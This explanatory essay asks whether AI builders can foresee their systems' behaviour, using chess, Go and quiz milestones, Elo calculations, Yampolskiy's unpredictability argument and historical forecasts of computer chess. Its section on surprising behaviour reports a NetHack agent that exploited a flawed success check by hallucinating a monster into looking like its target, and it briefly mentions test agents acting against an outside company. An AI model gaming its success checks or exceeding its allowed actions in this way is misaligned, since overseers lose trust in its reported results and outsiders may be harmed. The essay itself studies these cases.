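# Can the makers of AI foresee its course? The evidence from chess, Go and quiz contests

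## What is being predicted, and what counts as superhuman?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people ordinarily solve by thinking, such as translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or playing chess. Games have served the field as a testing ground since the 1950s. A board game has fixed rules and a clear result, and there are strong human players to compare a program with, so a claim about the program's ability is fairly easy to check. Four contests became public landmarks:

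- 1997, chess: IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.
- 2011, *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz: IBM's Watson beat two champions of the show, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.
- 2016, Go, a board game of territory on a 19×19 grid: AlphaGo, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 4 to 1.
- 2017, chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess): DeepMind's AlphaZero, a single learning algorithm that trained separately for each game, beat a leading program in all three.

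People often cite these victories when arguing about whether AI's builders can foresee where it is going. They tend to conflate several kinds of prediction and several meanings of "better than humans".

### Behaviour, level and date

A prediction of behaviour is about what a system will do in a particular case, such as which move a chess program will make next. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played a match in Bonn against the program Deep Fritz. While the program was following its opening book, a stored library of first moves, the rules let Kramnik see its display, which showed the book moves and the weight on each. He could therefore predict its moves well during that phase. Once the book ran out, Deep Fritz calculated its moves, at up to eight million positions a second, and Kramnik had to rely on his own judgement to predict them.

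A prediction of level is about how strong a system will be, and doesn't require predicting its moves. When twelve chess programs played twelve Dutch masters at Hilversum in 1989, the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik expected a 6–6 tie, but the masters won 8½ to 3½. Developers face the same sort of question about how much better a new version of a program will be than the old one whenever they plan one.

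A forecaster can be right about when an advance will come and wrong about the kind of program that will produce it, or the reverse. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, and in 1989 he lost 4–0 to a machine. His bet did not specify how a machine would eventually beat him.

Success at one of these forecasts does not guarantee success at another. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that link a model's performance to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, call such laws highly predictive over a limited range, but describe predicting AI progress as notoriously difficult. A scaling law takes computing power as given, while predicting a date also requires a forecast of how much computing power there will be and how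 well developers will use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective" computing power by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10, with a warning that the errors compound. If the factor for algorithms were 2 instead of 3, the total after ten years would be smaller by a factor of about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power).

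### How the systems work

Tree search chooses a move by examining sequences of possible moves and replies. In chess, White has twenty possible first moves and Black has twenty replies, which makes 400 lines of play, and the number keeps growing with each move. The program follows these lines to some depth and scores the final positions with an evaluation function (a crude one just counts the pieces). It assumes the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, and it plays the move whose worst outcome is best. This method works badly in Go, where a player may have several hundred points to choose from and no simple count shows who is ahead. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced a variant, Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a position by playing many games from it to the end, more or less at random, and counting the wins.

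Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, say 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an algorithm then adjusts the program to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. What the program learns is usually stored in a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In self-play, the program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and training needs no record of human games. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, tree search explored those moves, and self-play supplied the games from which the network learned.

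A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to make the one that came next more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. They usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Unlike a chess engine, which takes only chess positions as input, a language model can take any written question.

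### Measuring level with Elo ratings

Chess has a ready-made scale for level. The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers yields the expected score between the players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

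Suppose A is rated 400 points above B. The exponent is then −400/400, or −1. Ten to the power of −1 is 0.1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. B's is about 0.09, a tenth as much. A would score 0.91 per game by winning 91 of a hundred games and losing the other nine, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

Ratings move after each game by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 10 for top players. A player with an expected score of 0.91 gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. A rating that is too high or too low therefore drifts towards the player's real strength.

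On such a scale, the date when machines passed humans is less clear than the landmark of 1997 suggests. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, puts an early program at about 800 points in 1957, roughly the level of a human beginner. It dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. Chess programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, although AI Impacts has doubts about its sources for the early figures. For Go, the group puts the time at over thirty years.

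Under the formula, a lead of 51 points means an expected score of about 0.57, which is only a slight edge. By July 2020 the best engine was rated 3558, against a human record of 2882, and that gap would mean an expected score of about 0.98. However, Elo ratings are valid only within the pool of players whose games produced them, and Rybka's rating comes from a Swedish list of chess computers while Kasparov's comes from human tournaments. The 2020 gap is large enough that the engine would still be ahead even if the two lists were considerably mismatched, but the 2006 gap is not, so that year is best treated as approximate.

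### What "superhuman" leaves open

A narrow system does one task, or a few related ones, because its builders designed or trained it for nothing else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on which kinds of AI people should and should not build, adds that narrow AI lacks transfer, the use of ability gained on one task to do better on another. Superhuman performance means doing better than the best humans on a stated task under stated conditions. People often leave out the conditions when they repeat a claim of superhuman performance, though in games the conditions can decide who wins.

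Whether a program beats the best humans can depend on how much time the players have. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3. It won 3–1 over four games with about five minutes a side, and 1½–½ over two games with fifteen minutes a side. Anand won 1½–½ over the two games at normal tournament pace. Eight games are too few to be sure, but the results are consistent with the program being better than Anand at fast chess but not yet at slow chess.

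Whether a program counts as superhuman also depends on the rules. The last known human win against a top chess program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. But in 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started each game without one of its knights. For years, Go programs won some games against professionals on a small 9×9 board but could not beat a professional on the full board without a head start.

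A match against a champion tests a machine against one person over a few games, and two equal players will often finish six games at 3½–2½. AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue's win does not imply that its rating was higher than Kasparov's. The strongest player is also not always the most dangerous opponent for a machine. The man-versus-machine tournaments held in The Hague from 1986 drew specialists in anti-computer tactics, who aimed at the programs' weaknesses.

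The word "superhuman" is harder to apply outside contests like chess. Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a better player is one who scores more. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) discusses games in which the players' interests partly coincide, such as bargaining, where it is not always clear what "superhuman" would mean. The paper's definition relies partly on the judgement of human experts.

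Even for the famous systems, the label "superhuman" is unsettled. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance and generality. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) The paper's performance levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms every human. It rates AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman, Deep Blue and AlphaGo as exceptional, and Watson as competent.

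Other sources use "superhuman" more freely. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) applies the same scheme and rates AlphaGo superhuman, though "not competent at anything else". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* counts Deep Blue and Watson among the systems that arguably achieved a narrow superhuman intelligence. Part of the disagreement over Watson may come from the name, which IBM also gave to commercial products, and Morris and colleagues call their ratings approximate. Still, when a system of the same name is rated "competent" in one place and "superhuman" in another, there is reason to ask what was measured.

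### General superiority

General superiority is a much larger claim. It means being better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They rule out AlphaGo, along with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

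A formula makes the distance between the two claims easier to see. Genewein and colleagues take their bearings from a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which one can write as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, and V is the reward the system can expect on that task. The sum runs over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the total, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. But it does show that a perfect chess program would have a high V for chess and not necessarily for any other task.

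Someone has to pick a finite set of tasks, and that choice can determine whether a system qualifies. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out abilities that no one pays for. Morris and colleagues require that a general system be able to learn new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims a system is general chooses the set. The reason to include unfamiliar tasks in the definition is that a developer cannot tune a system in advance to tasks that nobody has disclosed.

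A system can also fall between the two categories. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and they expect the first system of roughly human-level generality to already be superhuman at many tasks. Being very strong on some tasks but weak on others that people find easier is often called jaggedness.

### Two inferences from the games

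A surprising result from one machine does not show that everything about future AI systems is unforeseeable. People often argue that AI's future can't be foreseen because a machine won when experts thought it would not, or made a move that none of them would have considered, but each such surprise is about a particular move, playing strength or year. It also matters who was surprised, because a result can astonish the public, or even professional players, when the developers had good grounds to expect it.

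The other argument is that because a machine now beats the best humans at a game long regarded as a mark of intelligence, machines will soon beat humans at everything. It assumes that whatever enabled the machine to win will also work on other tasks. This assumption has some appeal because Deep Blue played only chess, while twenty years later a single algorithm learned three games. But all three are two-player board games with exact rules, no hidden information and an unambiguous result.

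## Can the makers of a system predict what it will do?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, the maker of a machine should always be able to predict what it will do, since it only carries out the maker's orders.

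Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often took him by surprise, partly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry. More fundamentally, he rejected the idea that a person who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. For example, someone who writes a short program to list prime numbers can explain every line and prove that only primes will appear, but has to run the program, or do the same arithmetic by hand, to find out that the millionth prime is 15,485,863. Turing also expected that people who taught a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it, though they might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

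Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a learning machine of this sort, a checkers program that he described in 1959. It scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It then looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it found there and adjusted the weights to bring its first score closer to the later one. Samuel chose the list of possible features, but the program set the weights as it played, and it soon played better checkers than he did.

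Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that such programs gave grounds for concern. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He reported that after ten to twenty hours of training, a checkers program could be markedly better than the person who had programmed it, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen.

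Wiener granted that people might, in principle, eventually understand any machine they built. But he worried that, because machines work faster than people think, the understanding might come only after the machine had finished. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The article's best-known line, that learning machines may develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers", appears under the title, but Wiener's claims in the text are more careful.

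Samuel disagreed, and *Science*, which had published Wiener's article in May 1960, published Samuel's refutation that September. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he insisted, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He had not changed his mind by the time of *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), which contrasted the 1960 article with an earlier paper of Wiener's that he found level-headed. In a letter from the same file, he called Wiener's concern about the dangers of automation an "obsession".

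Both men could be right, because Samuel was talking about where a program's behaviour comes from and Wiener about whether anyone can work it out in time. Samuel's rules determined how the checkers program changed its weights and chose its moves, but he could not work through them in his head fast enough to keep up with it. His refutation therefore does not answer Wiener's point about prediction. Still, the program gives less reason for alarm than Wiener suggested, because Samuel could have predicted with near certainty that it would make only legal checkers moves, however original its tactics were.

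### Predicting the result but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves, and he and Nick Bostrom repeated the argument in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The programmers played chess far below Kasparov's level. If they could have predicted Deep Blue's move in any position, they could have played those moves against Kasparov themselves, which would have made them at least as strong as their machine.

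Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves in order to build a machine that played better than they did. If they had stored a move they had chosen for every position, they would have known what Deep Blue would do, but it would have played no better than they did. Instead, they wrote a program that searched possible continuations for the most promising one. They had good reason to expect that its moves would tend to lead to won positions, even though they could not predict how it would respond to a particular attack on its king. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, later took up the argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which quotes Yudkowsky's description of "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

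The formula for expected scores makes this balance visible. Its only inputs are the two players' ratings, so a person can use it without knowing how to play chess at all. For a program playing against its own programmer, it gives:

| Program's lead in rating points | Program's expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

A programmer can expect to lose almost every game against a program rated 1,000 points higher. As the program improves, the result becomes easier for the programmer to guess, but the program's moves probably become harder to guess, because more of them depend on consequences that the programmer cannot see.

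However, unpredictable moves are no reason to expect a win. A program that picks legal moves at random is harder to predict than Deep Blue, and it loses to almost anyone. Confidence that a program will win has to come from something else, such as its record against rated opponents or an understanding of how it searches.

How confidently makers can predict a result also depends on the opponent. Deep Blue's programmers could be sure that it would beat them, and fairly sure that it would beat most grandmasters. They had much less basis for predicting the match that made it famous, against Kasparov, and the final score was as close as one would expect between equals.

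### A proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy turned the argument about Deep Blue into a general proof about superintelligence. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which actions a system smarter than people will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
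3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's standard is to predict "precisely and consistently", which means naming the exact action every time. Suppose an observer has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each of a program's moves correctly, and the guesses are independent. The chance of getting forty moves in a row right is 0.9 to the fortieth power, or about 1.5 per cent. Even an observer who is right 99 per cent of the time has only a 67 per cent chance. Both observers fail Yampolskiy's standard, though most people would say that they predict the program very well.

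Yampolskiy's proof shows only that there is at least one decision a person cannot predict. He accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and describes his result as a limit on how well they can do. He expects the limit to matter most for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains. But the proof contains no quantities, so it cannot show whether the limit is 99 per cent or 10 per cent. He also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. This can't be right in general, since a beginner's blunders can surprise a master too.

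In chess, being able to predict a decision very nearly entails being able to make it, because anyone who can name a move can also play it. Whether the prediction shows skill at chess depends on how the forecaster came to know the move. Kramnik could predict the opening moves of Deep Fritz without being as strong as the program, because he could read them off its display. Similarly, a programmer with a second copy of a chess program can give it the same position and the same amount of time, and read off the move it chooses. Small differences in timing can change the outcome of a search, but the forecast will usually be good. The programmer can play better chess this way only by relying on the program, as anyone with a chess engine can.

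Yampolskiy could reply that running a copy of a system is watching it, not predicting it. That is a fair way to use the word, but it limits the conclusion to what people can work out unaided. Developers have copies of their systems, and running a copy before release is the most useful kind of forecast available to them. However, the copy has to receive the same input as the original. Chess has too many possible games to try them all in advance, and outside games nobody can list every situation a system will meet.

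In other activities, predicting an action depends less on being able to perform it than it does in chess. A patient can predict that a surgeon will take out an inflamed appendix without being able to take one out. The patient cannot predict each movement of the scalpel, but usually does not need to.

Matching a system's decisions in one field does not make a person as smart as the system. A ten-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, and can predict that a superintelligence will never lose at it, but the child matches the superintelligence only in that game. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the person can match the system's decisions in every field. It therefore guarantees that the person will fail to predict at least one decision, but not that this will happen in any given field.

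Yampolskiy cites two results from theoretical computer science that do not depend on anyone being smarter than anyone else. Rice's theorem states that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that the only way to learn what some processes do is to run them. Neither result prevents a programmer from proving something about a particular program, for instance that it will always play a legal move within three minutes. Yampolskiy also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one describes them in less detail. Similarly, a chess program's score over a hundred games may be easier to predict than its next move.

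Some predictions rest on limits that intelligence does not remove. Yampolskiy quotes the claim that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. He also quotes Bostrom, who expects economic reasoning to predict some behaviour of competing superintelligent agents. Such forecasts can rule out many actions, but they can't identify which one an agent will take.

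Yampolskiy claims too much when he applies the argument to existing systems. He writes that the developers of Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaZero could predict only that their system would try to win. They could also predict that it would keep to the rules, and they could estimate its strength from test games. He adds that the developers of AGI are in exactly the same situation, but they may well be in a worse one. The rules of chess define winning exactly, and a developer can have a program play thousands of test games. Yampolskiy notes that in harder cases people may not know precisely what the goal is, or may have only a phrase such as "make the world better". Both the outcome and the actions are then harder to predict.

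*Keep the Future Human* also describes AI systems as inherently unpredictable, but because they learn to achieve goals without anyone telling them how. That reason would apply to weak systems as much as to strong ones. Yampolskiy, too, allows that a program less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches possibilities that people find hard to think about. A surprising action is therefore poor evidence that a system is smarter than its makers.

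Anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves has to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. Yampolskiy calls this Vinge's Principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

### Move 37

The best-known example of an unforeseen move dates from 10 March 2016, in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played the 37th move of the game as a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth.

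*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their makers, includes accounts by two members of the AlphaGo team. In a 2020 interview reprinted there, David Silver recalled that one of AlphaGo's moves so shocked some Go players that they suspected the person placing its stones on the board had made an error. Marc Lanctot recalled watching with colleagues at DeepMind's London office, where Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and AlphaGo's technology, was explaining the moves. The move took Baker aback, and he stopped talking for a moment before trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it. The group spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go and discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

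These people had helped build the system or had inside knowledge of it, but they did not foresee the move or understand it at once. One of AlphaGo's creators said at the time of the match that the team had no idea what moves it would come up with, because they had made the training data and the learning algorithm but did not control the moves.

One of AlphaGo's neural networks predicted human play rather than AlphaGo's own. It had learned from records of human games to estimate how likely a person was to make each possible move, and the search used these estimates to decide which moves to look at first. Silver told *Wired* in 2016 that he had checked the calculations for move 37 and found that the network had estimated the probability of a human playing it at one in ten thousand. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have played it about thirty times as often,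 so the network had learned that people avoid such moves.

The record of the calculation also showed why AlphaGo made the move anyway. Its search went beyond the moves a human would be likely to play. It looked at where each move led and estimated the chance of winning from there, using what the system had learned in games against itself, and these estimates favoured the shoulder hit. The developers could read these numbers afterwards, but they could not find the kind of reason a Go teacher would give, such as which group of stones the move was meant to support, so Baker and his colleagues had to supply one themselves.

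Accounts differ on how much the move mattered. Silver said it ended up winning the game. The professional player An Younggil called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit", but also praised Lee's answer and thought control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee, who resigned after 211 moves, said he had never felt ahead.

AlphaGo's developers could predict a general feature of its play because they knew what it was designed to maximise. It chose moves for the probability of winning and ignored the size of the win. It would prefer a 99 per cent chance of winning by one and a half points to an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty, so it could be expected to make moves that looked slack once it was ahead. Later in the same game, commentators took its 167th move for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. Someone who knew the objective would have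 had reason to question that judgment.

### How often do systems surprise their makers?

Move 37 is one of 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*. Sixteen are new, and ten come from the public record, such as interviews and published papers. Together they represent the work of more than a hundred researchers. Dharna and colleagues asked on social media and through their own contacts for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. They also approached researchers they thought had a good story. They mostly left out demonstrations in which testers deliberately tried to provoke manipulative behaviour.

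A collection made in this way cannot be used to estimate how often surprises happen. Twenty-six surprises would be a rate of 26 per cent in a hundred experiments, but 0.026 per cent in a hundred thousand. Nobody counted the experiments that went as expected, since the call did not ask about them, and nobody knows how many surprises went unreported. Dharna and colleagues may be right to conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, but stories chosen for being surprising cannot establish it. The collection does show that surprises occur in many branches of the field and that similar ones recur under different training methods.

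One of the stories concerns NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. To encourage the agent to explore, they added a second reward based on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, far more than the researchers had expected, so they looked at what it was doing. It was staying on the first level and hunting for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle because it did not take hallucinations into account.

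This case shows a limit of the argument about Deep Blue. The researchers correctly predicted that training would raise the agent's reward, but they wrongly assumed that a higher reward would mean reaching the Oracle. A chess program rewarded for checkmate has to deliver checkmate to get the reward. For most other tasks, developers have to write a test of success, and a forecast that the system will succeed is only as reliable as that test. Agents trained with earlier methods had not found the loophole, so a record of weaker agents playing as intended would not have warned anyone. Agents also act in ways their developers did not intend outside games, as in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing acted against an outside company.

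A program can also surprise its maker by discovering something. In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program combined simulated versions of his laboratory equipment, such as lasers and beam splitters, and calculated what each arrangement would produce. Krenn allowed it two crystals, each of which could emit a pair of photons with three possible linked states, or "colours". He took the upper limit to be three times three, or nine, dimensions of entanglement. When he came back a week later, the program had found an arrangement with ten.

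Krenn had written the simulator, but he needed several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand what had happened. He had assumed that each crystal would supply one pair of photons. In the program's design, all four photons came from one crystal or all four from the other, in a quantum superposition of the two possibilities, and which crystal they came from supplied the extra dimension. The trick resembled an experiment that Leonard Mandel's group had published in 1991, which Krenn had not known about. Krenn had put in every rule that led to the result, as Samuel would have insisted, but the explanation came only after the machine had finished, as Wiener had warned. Once the physicists understood the idea, they could apply it to many other cases by hand.

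## Did anyone foresee when a machine would win at chess?

Garry Kasparov resigned the last game of his rematch with Deep Blue on 11 May 1997. By then people had been predicting when a machine would win for forty years, and their forecasts can be checked against that date. The forecasters included founders of AI, a chess master who had bet his own money, Kasparov himself and the engineers who built Deep Blue.

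### Forecasts without a trend

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave the banquet address at an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell. The published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". It also predicted that in the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

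Simon told his audience that he could not go into the detailed evidence. Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of what he did offer. He admitted that very few programs yet solved problems by rules of thumb. One played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others could handle the basics of chess. With so few programs, nobody could have measured how fast computer chess was improving.

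The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), which opened with ironic advice for anyone wanting to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell's reply, also titled *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one.

Bellman was right that the chess prediction was wrong. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that the best program reached the level of an average tournament player in about 1966, a year before the deadline. AI Impacts puts programs at about 800 Elo points in 1957. They would have had to gain about 200 points a year to reach a world champion's level, roughly 2,800, in time. They actually took 49 years, gaining an average of 43 points a year.

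David Levy's bet began at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968. Levy, then the Scottish champion, had just beaten John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a friendly game. According to Levy's account in Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), McCarthy said a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. Other researchers later joined and raised the stakes to £1,250.

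Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program that ran on a mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the score as 3½–1½. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

In 1973 Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book" (reproduced on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site). He thought so because he had seen no conceptual progress in more than two decades. He was right about the bet, and probably about the ten-year extension too, since his 4–0 defeat came only in 1989. But he was wrong about the champion, because programs turned out not to need new concepts to improve.

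In 1984, a panel of experts at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) still could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

### What an extra half-move was worth

Early chess programmers disagreed about how a program should choose its moves. Hsu and colleagues describe an "emulation camp", which wanted programs to reason as people do, and an "engineering camp", which would accept whatever worked. As long as that question was open, nobody could say how much stronger a faster computer would make a chess program.

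The engineers prevailed in the 1970s. Their programs used tree search, following a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon had outlined in 1949. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes all modern chess machines as clones, in one way or another, of Chess 4.5, a program from the 1970s. Once everyone was building the same kind of program, progress came largely from searching deeper, and programmers could measure how much the extra depth improved play.

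A ply, the unit of search depth, is one move by one side. A typical chess position offers about 38 moves, so each additional ply would multiply the work by about 38 if the program examined every move. Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces this by skipping moves that cannot affect the choice. For example, if a move would let the opponent take the queen for nothing, the program can reject it without looking at the opponent's other replies. At best, the program has to examine every move at one ply but only one move at the next. Two plies together then multiply the work by about 38, so each ply multiplies it by the square root of 38, or about six.

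Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who had built the chess machine Belle with a colleague, measured how much searching one ply deeper improved Belle's play. He had versions of Belle that searched to different fixed depths play each other and calculated their ratings from the results. Between three and nine plies, each additional ply added roughly 200 points, which gives the deeper version an expected score of 0.76. Other researchers later ran similar experiments with their own programs, and the deeper version scored between 70 and 80 per cent.

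With this result, a forecast of computer speed becomes a forecast of playing strength. Suppose that speed doubles every 18 months. One more ply needs six times the speed, or about 2.6 doublings, and these take 3.9 years. The yearly gain is therefore

200 points / (1.5 years × log₂ 6) ≈ 52 points a year

Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, reports that Belle became the first program with a United States master's rating in September 1983, at 2203. A program that started there and gained 52 points a year would have reached Bobby Fischer's retirement rating of 2780 at the end of 1994. By Levy's figures, the best programs had been improving faster than that, from about 1600 in 1974 to 2203 in 1983, or 66 points a year, as programmers improved their software and built special machines as well as using faster computers. At that rate, a program would have reached 2780 in 1992.

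A projection from search depth alone gives a later date. Thompson recalled roughly calculating that a program would match the world's best players at 12 or 13 plies. If Belle searched eight plies in 1983 and each further ply took 3.9 years, a program would reach 12 in about 1999. All of these dates are within five years of the actual one, although it is easier to pick the right figures in hindsight.

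According to an earlier rule of thumb, doubling a program's speed added 100 rating points, or about 250 points per ply. Thompson found that this held between four and six plies, but that ratings rose more slowly at greater depths. Other researchers saw no clear decline in the gain per ply up to nine plies, so it is unclear where the gains begin to shrink.

Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn give a much lower estimate of 50 to 70 points per additional ply. At that rate, faster computers alone would add only 13 to 18 points a year. The gain per ply probably declines with depth because a program that already searches nine plies ahead makes fewer mistakes that a tenth ply would correct. Games between versions of the same program may also exaggerate the benefit of depth against human opponents, who have different strengths and weaknesses.

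### The forecasts of 1988 to 1990

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied. Ten months later Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title, lost a tournament game in California to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. Levy had made a better forecast in 1984, when he had seen programs' ratings rise for a decade. He predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994.

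By the summer of 1990, three of Deep Thought's builders had moved to IBM and were planning its successor, later named Deep Blue. Hsu and colleagues published their forecast that October. Deep Thought was examining 750,000 positions a second and performing at slightly over 2600. The new machine would examine about a billion a second, roughly 1,300 times as many. Searching one ply deeper, meaning one more move by one side, required examining six times as many positions, so the added speed would allow four more plies. At 200 rating points per ply, that would add 800 points. They therefore expected a rating of 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's record, provided that the observed relation between speed and strength held.

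They wrote that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger. With their other planned improvements, they expected it to beat the champion, "perhaps as soon as 1992". The wording was cautious, but the calculation extrapolated a relation that Thompson had measured at three to nine plies to a machine that would search 14 or 15.

Kasparov told them privately that a machine of that speed might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.) He thought the very best players could prepare for a machine by studying its weaknesses. This was a better argument than his answer in Paris, because it concerned something that ratings do not measure.

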